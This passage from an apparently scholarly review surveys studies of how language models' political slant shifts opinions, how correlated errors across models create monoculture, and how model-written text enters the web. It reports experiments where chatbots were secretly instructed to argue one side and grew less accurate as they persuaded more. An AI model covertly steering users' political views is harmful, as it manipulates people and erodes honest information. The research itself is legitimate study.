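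Members of the same group ran two similar experiments on more contentious issues, with 2,582 people, in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024). The issues included standardized testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the assistant's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale and reports that it occurred even among people who did not accept the suggested text.

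That detail complicates the obvious explanation that people come to believe what they have written under their own name. Repeatedly seeing one side's arguments while writing may be enough to shift their views. But in each of these experiments, the researchers chose an opinion and set up the assistant to suggest text supporting it in sentence after sentence. An ordinary email assistant has few chances to do this when finishing a note about a meeting, so the half-point shift is closer to an upper limit on the effect of default slant than an estimate of it.

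### Warnings and awareness

Knowing about the slant seems to protect people very little. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, but their views still shifted. Most of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants did not notice the assistant's bias. Neither warning people before the task nor telling them about the bias afterwards reduced the shift by much.

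In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the 54% of people with a slanted model who recognized its slant were influenced about as much as those who did not. This is weaker evidence than the evidence from the warnings, because the researchers asked about bias only after the conversation and could not assign people to notice it. People the model had persuaded may have been less inclined to call it biased. The slanted conditions also had fewer than 100 people from each party, too few to detect a modest difference. Participants who said they knew more than most people about AI moved less in some of the comparisons, but only one difference was statistically significant at the usual level.

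The results are relevant to the federal neutrality rules described above, which allow partisan judgments that the user can readily see. People who can see a slant can choose another product, but seeing it may not make much difference to those who keep using the same one.

### Two tests of default slant

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an ordinary model's framing affects readers when its facts are correct. The researchers had 1,912 Americans read about two little-known events: the Seattle general strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led to the first departments of ethnic studies. One group read Wikipedia's account. The other three read summaries by GPT-4o, written with a liberal framing, a conservative framing,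 or no political instruction. Participants then gave their opinions on related current issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the default summaries 3.57. Readers of summaries with a deliberately liberal framing averaged 3.67, and those who read the conservative framing averaged 3.36. The default summaries thus moved opinion about half as far from the Wikipedia average as the liberal ones did.

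The difference is small (0.14 standard deviations) and uncertain. With about 480 readers per version, the 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to about 0.19 points. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. Splitting a sample makes effects harder to detect, but a further analysis that weighed the evidence for no effect moderately favoured that conclusion in all three groups. This combination of results could arise if, by chance, slightly more liberals received the default summaries, which would raise the overall average without changing anyone's mind.

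The evidence that the text itself was slanted is firmer. GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, and it still did so after the researchers removed an instruction to write as a historian and teacher.

Aldahoul and colleagues tested default slant in conversation, choosing models by their measured positions on each topic. On policing, for example, some participants talked to GPT-4o or GLM 5 Turbo, which took liberal positions, and others to Grok 4.3 or Claude 4.6 Sonnet, which took conservative ones. In some conversations the model only answered questions, while in others it had a hidden instruction to argue for its side. The 1,523 participants gave 6,072 yes-or-no answers about policies on taxes, gun control, immigration and policing.

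Aldahoul and colleagues found that the unsteered models moved people by −0.2 percentage points, a shift very slightly away from the model's own position and indistinguishable from zero. Neither the liberal nor the conservative models had a detectable effect by themselves. Steering made a difference of 10.6 points. A model told to present both sides had no more effect than no conversation. The effects did not detectably depend on how familiar participants were with language models, how much they trusted them or how widely they followed the news.

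| | Shu and colleagues | Aldahoul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,912 | 1,523 |
| Subject | Two little-known historical events | Four familiar areas of policy |
| Contact with the model | Reading two summaries | Conversations of a few minutes |
| Answers | Five-point scale | Yes or no |
| Comparison for default slant | Wikipedia's account | Models with the opposite lean, and no conversation |
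| Effect of default slant | 0.10 points to the left | −0.2 percentage points |
| Effect of steering | 0.21 points to the left or 0.11 to the right | 10.6 percentage points more than default |

The researchers stopped recruiting at this stage because more participants would almost certainly not have changed the result. They had set the smallest effect they would consider meaningful in advance, and the data ruled out an effect that large. But that threshold was not especially low. The published figures imply a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a one-point shift, which is larger than the effect Vargiu and Nai attribute to political advertising.

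An earlier version of the same paper reached the opposite conclusion. In early 2025, Aldahoul and colleagues had 1,500 people answer policy questions, some after talking to a chatbot with an extreme position on the topic. People who had used the chatbot were 5 points more likely to give the answer it favoured, and the researchers concluded that models can influence people who are only looking for information.

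The apparent persuasion in that first experiment could have come from people spending longer thinking about the questions. The typical participant spent 225 seconds on a question with a chatbot and 16 seconds on one without. Each question came with a single model, so its chatbot always leaned the same way. If a few minutes' thought makes people somewhat more favourable to, say, a ban on assault rifles, this would have looked like persuasion by a model that favoured a ban. The newer experiment assigned models of both leans to the same topic, so any general effect of stopping to think would largely cancel out. The models also changed between the two versions, which could explain part of the difference, but the newer result still deserves more weight.

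### Why the results differ

Daniel Karell, one of Shu's co-authors, thinks it mattered that the events were obscure. He told Dolan (2026, *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*) that summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, since many people already hold strong views about them. Lin and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because support for a ballot measure on psychedelics was much easier to influence than support for Trump or Harris.

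Fisher and colleagues unexpectedly found that their neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left on two little-known topics that liberals tend to support, multifamily housing and a wildlife law from 1900. The model had declined to take a position on 76% of the items in the Political Compass Test, so a questionnaire would have been little help in predicting this. The experiment had no group that learned about the topics in some other way, so the shift may not be specific to the model. For example, most people may approve of the wildlife law once they learn what it does.

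Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because the steered models in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment changed people's answers on taxes, guns and immigration. Opinions on these policies were evidently not too firm to move. The result also makes it less likely that conversations are a poor way to persuade people or that yes-or-no answers are too crude to register a change, because either problem should have made steering fail too.

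Research comparing conversation with written messages also gives no reason to expect conversation to persuade less. Hackenburg and colleagues found it considerably more persuasive than a written message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found interactive messages not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but not less so.

A yes-or-no question misses some changes in opinion. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve centred on the dividing line between yes and no. A shift of 0.14 standard deviations, the size of Shu and colleagues' effect, would change 5 or 6 answers in every 100, and Aldahoul and colleagues would have detected a change that large. On polarized issues fewer people are near the line, so the same shift would change fewer answers. The yes-or-no format may also explain a difference between the steering experiments. In Lin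 and colleagues' work, people who opposed the model's candidate moved the most, while in Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment people moved less when the model argued against their own party. An opponent who moved from 20 to 30 on a 100-point scale would still answer no to a yes-or-no question.

Shu and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so their result is the effect of reading GPT-4o instead of Wikipedia. That is the right comparison for someone who has switched from one to the other, but it can't show whether the default summaries moved readers to the left or Wikipedia's account moved them to the right.

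The most likely explanation is that the unsteered conversations were less slanted than the summaries. Anyone summarizing a strike has to decide where to begin and whose grievances to include, and the reader gets a finished account, while a user in a conversation can ask for the other side's arguments. Aldahoul and colleagues report that 50% of the unsteered conversations ended on the side the model had been chosen to represent, compared with 60% of the steered ones. If chance would produce about half, the positions these models took in one-word survey answers hardly appeared in the unsteered conversations. The replayed ChatGPT conversations described at the beginning also support this explanation, since most answers there were neutral.

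The disagreement may also be smaller than it looks. Shu and colleagues' interval begins close to zero and Aldahoul and colleagues' extends about two points either way, so a true effect of 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations would be compatible with both. To separate the remaining explanations, a researcher could have one group read GPT-4o's summary of the Seattle strike and another ask GPT-4o about the strike freely, then ask both groups the same questions.

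### What people learn from chatbots

Readers take away knowledge as well as opinions. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that chatbots were about as good as web search at improving people's political knowledge. This is reassuring for anyone who feared that chatbots would leave people misinformed, and web search is a realistic standard because most people would otherwise have used it. The finding does not rule out an effect on opinion. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, all the summaries were accurate, including those that moved readers to the left or right, so a person can learn true things about a strike and still get a one-sided picture of it.

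Accurate answers do not always improve people's judgment, either. Aldahoul and colleagues cite a controlled trial in which people saw ChatGPT's fact-checks of news headlines. ChatGPT was good at identifying false headlines, but its fact-checks did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

Steering makes the information less accurate. Across Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 81% of the models' checkable claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions they estimated to be most persuasive, a conversation contained about 22 checkable claims, of which almost 30%, or six or seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one in the average condition.

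The falsehoods do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues explicitly told a Llama model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. They take this as some evidence that the errors are a by-product of making a model more persuasive. They do not establish why the errors arise, but a model pressed for more and more facts may run short of true ones. If so, default slant should involve fewer such errors, because a model that is only answering a question is not being pressed for more evidence for one side.

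In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for the right-leaning candidate than for the left-leaning one, even though all were told to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai suspect an imbalance in the models' knowledge. The candidates' records and statements could also have contributed, since a model defending a candidate tends to repeat the arguments of that candidate's supporters. A campaign that steers a model may therefore misinform its audience more or less depending on its side, even if it doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

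### Months of use and self-chosen questions

All these experiments measured the effect of one or a few sessions, but many people now consult the same assistant every day. Karell told Dolan that small effects might accumulate over many uses of a chatbot, and Aldahoul and colleagues raise the same possibility. Nobody knows how fast such effects would build up, and the total effect would depend heavily on that rate.

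Let *e* be the effect of one exposure and *q* the share of an effect that remains when the next exposure comes. If every exposure adds the same amount, the total approaches

*e* / (1 − *q*)

Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 40% of the effect of a steered conversation remained after a month. For someone who reads one slanted answer a month, the total shift approaches 1.7 times the effect of a single answer. If a single answer moves the reader 0.10 points to the left, as Shu and colleagues measured, the total is 0.17 points, which is still slight. For someone who reads a slanted answer every day, a steady decline to 40% over a month leaves about 97% of the effect after each day, and the total approaches 33 times the effect of a single answer, or 3.3 points.

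A shift of 3.3 points on a five-point scale is absurd, as it would turn conservatives into extreme liberals. Later exposures must therefore add much less than the first, either because people have already heard the argument or because they hear the opposite from friends and the news. The formula also assumes that the effects of default slant fade at the same rate as those of steered conversations, which nobody has tested. Still, it shows that a one-session experiment can't distinguish a trivial long-term effect from a considerable one.

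The other gap is that the researchers chose the subject. Fisher and colleagues' participants used the model as they would a search engine on the obscure topics, and about 81% of their first messages asked what the thing was. About 6% asked for the model's opinion, compared with 48% when the task was to divide a budget. How much slant people encounter therefore depends on what they want from the model, and in ordinary life they also decide whether to ask about politics at all.

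Paid participants may also be more patient than ordinary users. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that people outside a survey would choose to keep up the long, demanding political discussions with an AI that were most persuasive. But people's choices could also make the effect of a slant larger outside experiments. People tend to look things up when they don't yet have an opinion, as with a candidate for local office or a strike that began this morning, and the experiments suggest that a default slant can matter most on those subjects.

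A study that filled both gaps would randomly assign people to assistants with different default slants, let them ask whatever they liked for several months, and survey them at intervals, including some time after they stopped using the assistants. It would need many participants because most of their questions would have nothing to do with politics.

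## Many applications on few models: correlated errors and narrower claims

A slant too small to change many minds in one sitting can still matter if millions of people receive the same one. Suppose ten news apps summarize a train strike and each makes small mistakes. If the mistakes are unrelated, some apps will overstate the drivers' pay demand and others will understate it. A reader who checks several apps will get a roughly accurate figure, and so will the public on average, even if each person reads only one. If all ten apps run on the same foundation model, they may all overstate the demand, and then neither checking a second app nor talking to someone who uses a different one will reveal the mistake.

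### The effective number of sources

How much several sources help depends on how strongly their errors correlate. An error here is any departure from the chosen comparison, so a slanted answer counts as well as a false one. Let the errors of *n* sources each have variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the average error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances of σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of ρσ², so

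Var(average) = [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*

For independent sources, the variance would be σ² / *n*. The effective number of sources is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally precise:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives a formula for how many independent votes n language model votes are worth when their errors have correlation ρ, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Ten apps with an error correlation of 0.6 count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6 independent apps. Ninety more apps would raise the number only to 1.66, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, or 1.67. The same limit applies when one model answers a question repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by the same model were worth between one and two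 independent ratings.

Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the sources share. Suppose every app leans left by 0.10 on a scale from −1 to +1, and its stance varies randomly from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.30.

| Sources | Random error of their average | Lean of their average |
|---|---|---|
| One app | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Ten apps, independent errors | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ten apps, error correlation 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

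The common lean does not show up in ρ either, since a correlation measures only whether errors rise and fall together around their averages. Ten apps could have uncorrelated errors and still all lean left by 0.10, so a study that reports only correlations can miss a shared slant. On American survey questions, all 43 models that Aldahoul and colleagues tested were by default on the Democratic side of the voters. Someone who consults several of those models instead of one will get the same lean with less noise.

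### Two firms and one ranking

Most of the theory about shared algorithms comes from research on hiring. In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) proved that a monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the judgments it replaces.

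In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the runner-up. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would have a separate ranking, and the top remaining candidate on that ranking may well be a better choice than the algorithm's runner-up.

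The firms might still choose the algorithm if it is accurate enough. When it is exactly as accurate as the evaluators, a firm whose rival uses it does better with its own, independent ranking. As the algorithm becomes more accurate, it reaches a point where the firm is indifferent between the two. At that point, the firm would do better if its rival went back to an evaluator, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore gain if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, each firm prefers it whatever the other does, although both end up with worse hires on average than before it existed.

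The proof requires that an independent opinion is worth having and that a less accurate rival leaves better candidates for others to choose. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that common models of ranking meet both conditions. Unlike the familiar comparison with a crop disease that wipes out every field planted with the same variety, the proof does not depend on an unusual event.

### Failing the same people

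A monoculture can also harm the people whom the algorithms judge. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced a measure of outcome homogenization, which is the extent to which the same people get bad outcomes from every system they deal with:

homogenization = observed rate of failure by all systems / rate expected if failures were independent

The expected rate is the product of the systems' separate failure rates. If three employers each wrongly reject 20% of applicants and their mistakes are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of applicants would be wrongly rejected by all three. If the actual figure is 4%, the measure is 4 / 0.8 = 5. A value of 1 means that the systems fail the same people as often as independent systems would.

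Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems built from the same components are more likely to fail the same people. Using German credit records and American census data, they trained classifiers on either the same sample of people or separate samples from the same population. Classifiers that shared a sample generally failed the same individuals more often than classifiers trained on separate samples. The error rates of the two sets were nearly identical, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. In the census data, the failures concentrated on particular individuals more than on racial groups, for which the measure of shared failure was close to 1.

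Sharing a foundation model had mixed effects on how often classifiers failed on the same people. In one experiment, the researchers built classifiers to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Classifiers trained from scratch shared more failures than those built on CLIP, a foundation model for images. The researchers suspect that CLIP's much broader training data kept the classifiers from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. When the researchers used CLIP but retrained only a final layer, the classifiers shared more failures than when they retrained the whole model. The same was true of text classifiers built on RoBERTa.

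Whether applications built on the same foundation model share failures therefore depends partly on how each company adapts the model. Most chat applications add a system prompt without changing the weights, which resembles the lighter kind of adaptation. If the results from these small classifiers carry over, such applications should share more failures than extensively fine-tuned products.

### Agreement on wrong answers

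Building applications on different foundation models would offer little protection if the models made the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 349 models to one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models to another. When two models in the larger group were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In the smaller group, the figures were 60% and 33%. When both models were wrong, they agreed more often if they came from the same company. They also agreed more often the more accurate they were, even when different companies had built them.

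Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms' choices had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3%.

Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the other models often outvoted it.

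*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise the count above 2.6. The corresponding figures for human annotators in the three datasets were between 4.0 and 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Getting the same answer from several chatbots is therefore weaker evidence than getting it from several independent sources.

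The highest correlation comes from forecasting. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Part of this correlation comes from measuring error as the forecast minus the outcome, which was either 0 or 1. By that measure, three models that always answered 50% would have had perfectly correlated errors. Stronger evidence of shared error is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes" outcomes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts cannot cancel out a bias they have in common.

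All these results depend on what counts as independent. Some wrong options seem plausible to nearly everyone, so people who err would also agree more often than random guessing predicts. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that estimates of monoculture can fall almost to zero when an analyst chooses a different baseline, or other models and questions. Kohli adjusted for the difficulty of each item, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed about it. On the main dataset, this adjustment explained only 7 to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. It would miss questions that mislead models but not people, arguably the most important kind of shared failure.

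None of these studies measured the correlation between political slants in finished applications, and the 0.6 in the example above is only an illustration. The correlation is probably well below 1 for applications built on different companies' models. On X, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to only about half of the posts both had checked, and Grok and GPT mostly chose opposite parties in Convovo's election test.

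### Similar answers to open questions

Many political questions have no correct answer, so researchers also compare what models write freely. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each. Answers from different models had an average embedding similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is identical. Asked for a metaphor about time, the models most often called it a river. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some identical phrases in their advertisements for phone cases.

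Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected to the comparison behind these numbers. Jiang and colleagues had given the similarity of answers to unrelated requests as a reference, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and found that 20 to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original research exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction. The revised *Artificial Hivemind* describes its reference as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

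Time was also one of the least varied of 12 metaphor topics, which makes it a favourable example for the hivemind claim. Even so, 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models compared time to a river. Neither team collected human answers, and plenty of people would also think of a river first, so we can't tell how much of this is peculiar to models. Schaeffer and colleagues found that asking for variety in the prompt made the answers more diverse, so part of the uniformity is a default that users and application makers can change.

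### The range of claims

Two answers can resemble each other in wording and still tell the reader different things. Epistemic diversity is the variety of distinct claims about the world in a set of texts. One way to measure it is Hill-Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different habitats:

*D* = exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of all claims that make point *i*. Suppose a set of answers gives four causes for the strike: pay, safety, staffing and pensions. If each cause accounts for 25% of the claims, the sum is ln 4 and *D* is exactly 4. If pay accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, the sum is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.94, and *D* is e to the power of 0.94, or about 2.6. These answers are as varied as a set with 2.6 equally common causes. A simple count would give four in both cases, even though most readers in the second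 case hear only about pay.

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) applied this measure to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. The researchers used 200 kinds of request, such as "write me an essay about" a topic, for each of 155 topics. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and an algorithm grouped claims that implied each other. The researchers then reduced the samples so that each covered its model's range of claims about equally well. Otherwise, a model with many rare claims would have looked less diverse than it is.

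Diversity rose over the three years in every family except Qwen, with the largest increases for Gemma 3 and GPT-5. This contradicts the common view that models' answers are uniformly narrow and not improving. But every model still scored below the comparison sample of up to 40 web pages from a Google search for the topic's name. The search pages averaged 3,110 on the Hill-Shannon scale, while GPT-5, the best model, averaged 2,621. The true gap is larger than this, because the researchers could not fully adjust the search sample.

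In a statistical model of the results, retrieval raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models did worse, with estimated scores of roughly 1,130 for small models, 910 for medium ones and 720 for large ones. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so return to the same material. Retrieval helped most on topics where the search found varied pages. The United States was among the countries that gained most from it, perhaps because the researchers searched from there.

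The measure counts claims without checking whether they are true. A model that invents facts produces many distinct claims, which could account for some of the small models' advantage. The comparison with search also applies more to the public as a whole than to any one person. Forty pages have many authors, but someone who searches may read only two of those pages, and someone who asks a chatbot reads one answer. The gap shows how much variety of claims the public could lose if everybody switched from search to one model. The loss would be smaller if people used different models, to the extent that the models make different claims.

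Making the output more random doesn't seem to solve the problem. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models on questions with many valid answers and found that they often covered only a narrow part of the range, even at higher randomness settings. Personalization works against uniformity by giving users different answers, but the paper argues that variety may still be needed, because each user can get a needlessly narrow selection.

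### Which climate solutions disappear

A diversity score cannot show which claims are missing. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked pretrained and post-trained versions of eight families of open models for the best way to deal with climate change, then counted and compared the solutions the models proposed. They phrased the question in 64 ways, asked each wording 50 times, and sorted the answers into 48 topics.

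Post-training increased mentions of renewable energy the most, while mentions of political and social approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear energy all fell. Peter and colleagues report that large post-trained models were about 45 times more likely to mention renewable energy than the smaller pretrained ones, but this figure is a ratio of odds. If a pretrained model mentioned renewables in 20% of its answers, the odds would be 1 to 4, and odds 45 times higher would mean 92% of answers. That is a large increase, but less than fivefold. The figure also combines the effects of post-training and model size.

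A second test, on poverty and homelessness, found a similar narrowing. Post-trained models proposed universal basic income and worker retraining more often, and reforms of pensions and landlord rules less often. Peter and colleagues think the climate answers favor technical fixes over social change. That description does not fit basic income, which would require a major political decision. The lists don't follow a left-right pattern either, since alternative economic systems and nuclear energy usually have different supporters.

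Some of the narrowing may be reasonable. Many of the prompts asked for the single best solution in one sentence, which leaves little room for less common ideas. Renewable energy is also central to most climate plans. Inexpensive versions of newer models, including Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano, mentioned nuclear energy and carbon pricing more often than the post-trained open models did, but mentioned alternative economic systems even less often. ClimateGPT, a model fine-tuned for questions about the climate, kept more of the pretrained models' range, and prompting the newer models to brainstorm first recovered part of it. An application maker can therefore widen the range without waiting for the model's developer, though neither method restored every topic.

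### Essays with the same argument

A debate can also narrow when everyone gives the same reasons. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 essays from 195 *New York Times* debates with essays on the same questions by GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax. They counted an essay's main argument as unique if no other essay in the comparison made substantially the same one. Of the human arguments, 65.3% were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'.

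One debate asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models typically answered that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. The others made points that no model chose by default, including one about the search for the sacred in religious purification rituals. On yes-or-no questions, the models took strong positions in 63% of their essays, compared with 76% for people.

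The gap between 65.3% and 3.4% probably exaggerates the difference between people and models. The *Times* invited its contributors, and editors who want a debate have good reason to choose writers who disagree. The researchers also counted each human essay separately but reduced each model's several essays to one representative argument, which removed any variety within a model. Another of their tests avoids the second problem. Among essays that shared a main argument, 41.0% of people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of models'. People's points tended to be concrete, such as bicycle lanes separated from traffic, while the models' points tended to be general principles.

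When Kim, Chang and colleagues asked the models for a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the share of unique main arguments rose to between 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini. But each model still produced only about half of the arguments that people had made. Together, the five models from different companies produced 98% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that just one person had made.

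Post-training may be part of the cause. Six automated evaluators, two of them trained on human preferences, compared essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones and favoured the common arguments in 59 to 75% of debates. If developers train models on scores like these, the models will learn to prefer arguments that many people already make.

### Why a shared source can be better

Variety among apps has no value if they differ only in their mistakes. In the example at the start, the average of ten apps with correlated errors had a random error of 0.24 and a leftward lean of 0.10. A single shared source with a random error of 0.10 and no lean would be far better than that average. Even if the ten apps' errors were independent, their average would have about the same random error as the shared source and would still have its lean. High correlations therefore weaken the case for variety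 as well as the case for trusting agreement, since a single source can easily be more accurate than ten apps that are worth 1.6 independent ones.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) concludes that monoculture is less harmful than many scholars suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem. The paper rejects the objection that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one whichever algorithms the firms use. An applicant whom every firm ranks second can still get a job, because only one firm can hire the applicant they all rank first. The 20% without an interview in the simulated job market therefore need not mean higher unemployment.

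Hedden and Raghavan accept that firms with separate algorithms can make better choices together than firms with one algorithm of similar quality. But the firms could combine the separate algorithms into one. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of all the estimates made the best hires, slightly ahead of firms that each used their own estimate. Firms that shared a single estimate did worst. The simulations assumed independent errors, which Hedden and Raghavan call implausible. The Colombian law test shows that a simple vote among models with correlated errors can do worse than the best of those models.

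The objection they find most compelling is that if everyone learns from the same record and always picks what looks best, a good option that starts with bad luck may never get a second chance. Separate groups with separate records are more likely to discover it. But online platforms do try less promising options, and some users ignore recommendations, so the loss may be modest.

Relying on a shared source is an attractive solution only if people can tell which source is accurate. The researchers could identify the best model on the Colombian law test because it had an answer key, but there is no answer key for which side of a strike to mention first. If the public relied on one model for such questions, it could not easily find out that it had chosen badly. Using a variety of sources gives some protection against that.

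### From hiring to beliefs

Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring theorem depends on competition, because two firms cannot employ the same person. Any number of readers can believe the same explanation of a strike, so the theorem does not carry over to beliefs, at least not by the same mechanism.

The main defence of monoculture in hiring does not carry over to claims either. When the number of jobs is fixed, firms that share a ranking have to move down the list, but nothing forces one of ten apps to mention a safety complaint that the other nine leave out. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about film awards, where every jury is free to honour the same actor, though they add that juries would want to differ to keep an audience. Newspapers have a comparable reason to look for stories that others have missed. A chatbot's provider has less reason to differ, because someone who asks why the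 trains have stopped wants the best answer and seldom an unusual one. Exclusion is therefore a weak objection to shared algorithms in hiring but a stronger one when apps omit claims. The argument about exploration also applies, since an explanation that every model ranks low may never get the attention that would show it to be right.

Researchers could easily adapt the measure of outcome homogenization to omitted claims. They would count each omission as a failure and compare the share of claims missing from every application with the share expected if omissions were independent. Doing this for a sample of news events would show whether readers get anything new by switching applications.

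Arguments about errors cancelling out apply to beliefs about facts, such as how much the drivers are asking for. They apply less well to whether the strike is justified, because that question has no true value for an average to approach. Variety is still useful there, but mainly because it exposes people to arguments they might otherwise never encounter.

Correlated models produce correlated beliefs only if people adopt what the models tell them. Spiro looked for signs of this on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes, and after adjusting for that, Spiro found no detectable influence from the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. It also compared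 forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after the start of February 2023, when few people had been using a chatbot for long. Metaculus forecasters are more skilled than the models and have little reason to defer to them. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether chatbots influence people who now ask them about subjects they know little about.

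## When model-written text becomes source material

A model's slant can reach people who have never used that model. Suppose a small website publishes a model's account of the train strike. A search engine indexes the page, another company's chatbot retrieves it, and a commuter sees a link to what looks like a local news report. A year later, a developer may collect the same page as training data. Neither the commuter nor the developer can easily tell that the page's emphasis came from a model.

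This feedback loop works through both retrieval and training. Models retrieve model-written pages, sometimes within days of publication, and each page affects only the answers that draw on it. Developers also train new models on such pages, which takes months or years but could change a model's default slant. Unlike distillation, this training doesn't require anyone to choose a teacher model.

Researchers have observed most of the fast loop, finding model-written pages in search results and among chatbots' citations. For the slow loop, they have found plenty of model-written text in the web archives that developers use for training, but they have only simulated the next steps or tested them on very small models. Nobody has shown that such text has made a commercial model more slanted or narrowed the range of what the public believes.

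### How much text models now write

Estimates of how much web text is model-written vary widely, partly because studies measure different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text used to train models. It used two AI detectors and corrected for their errors, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022, when hardly any could have been model-written. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran one of the same detectors on English pages from Common Crawl, without correcting for its errors. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked only at newly published pages, while *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classified whole websites based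 on 15 pages from each.

| What the estimate covers | Date | Written or edited with AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All web pages | August 2026 | 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
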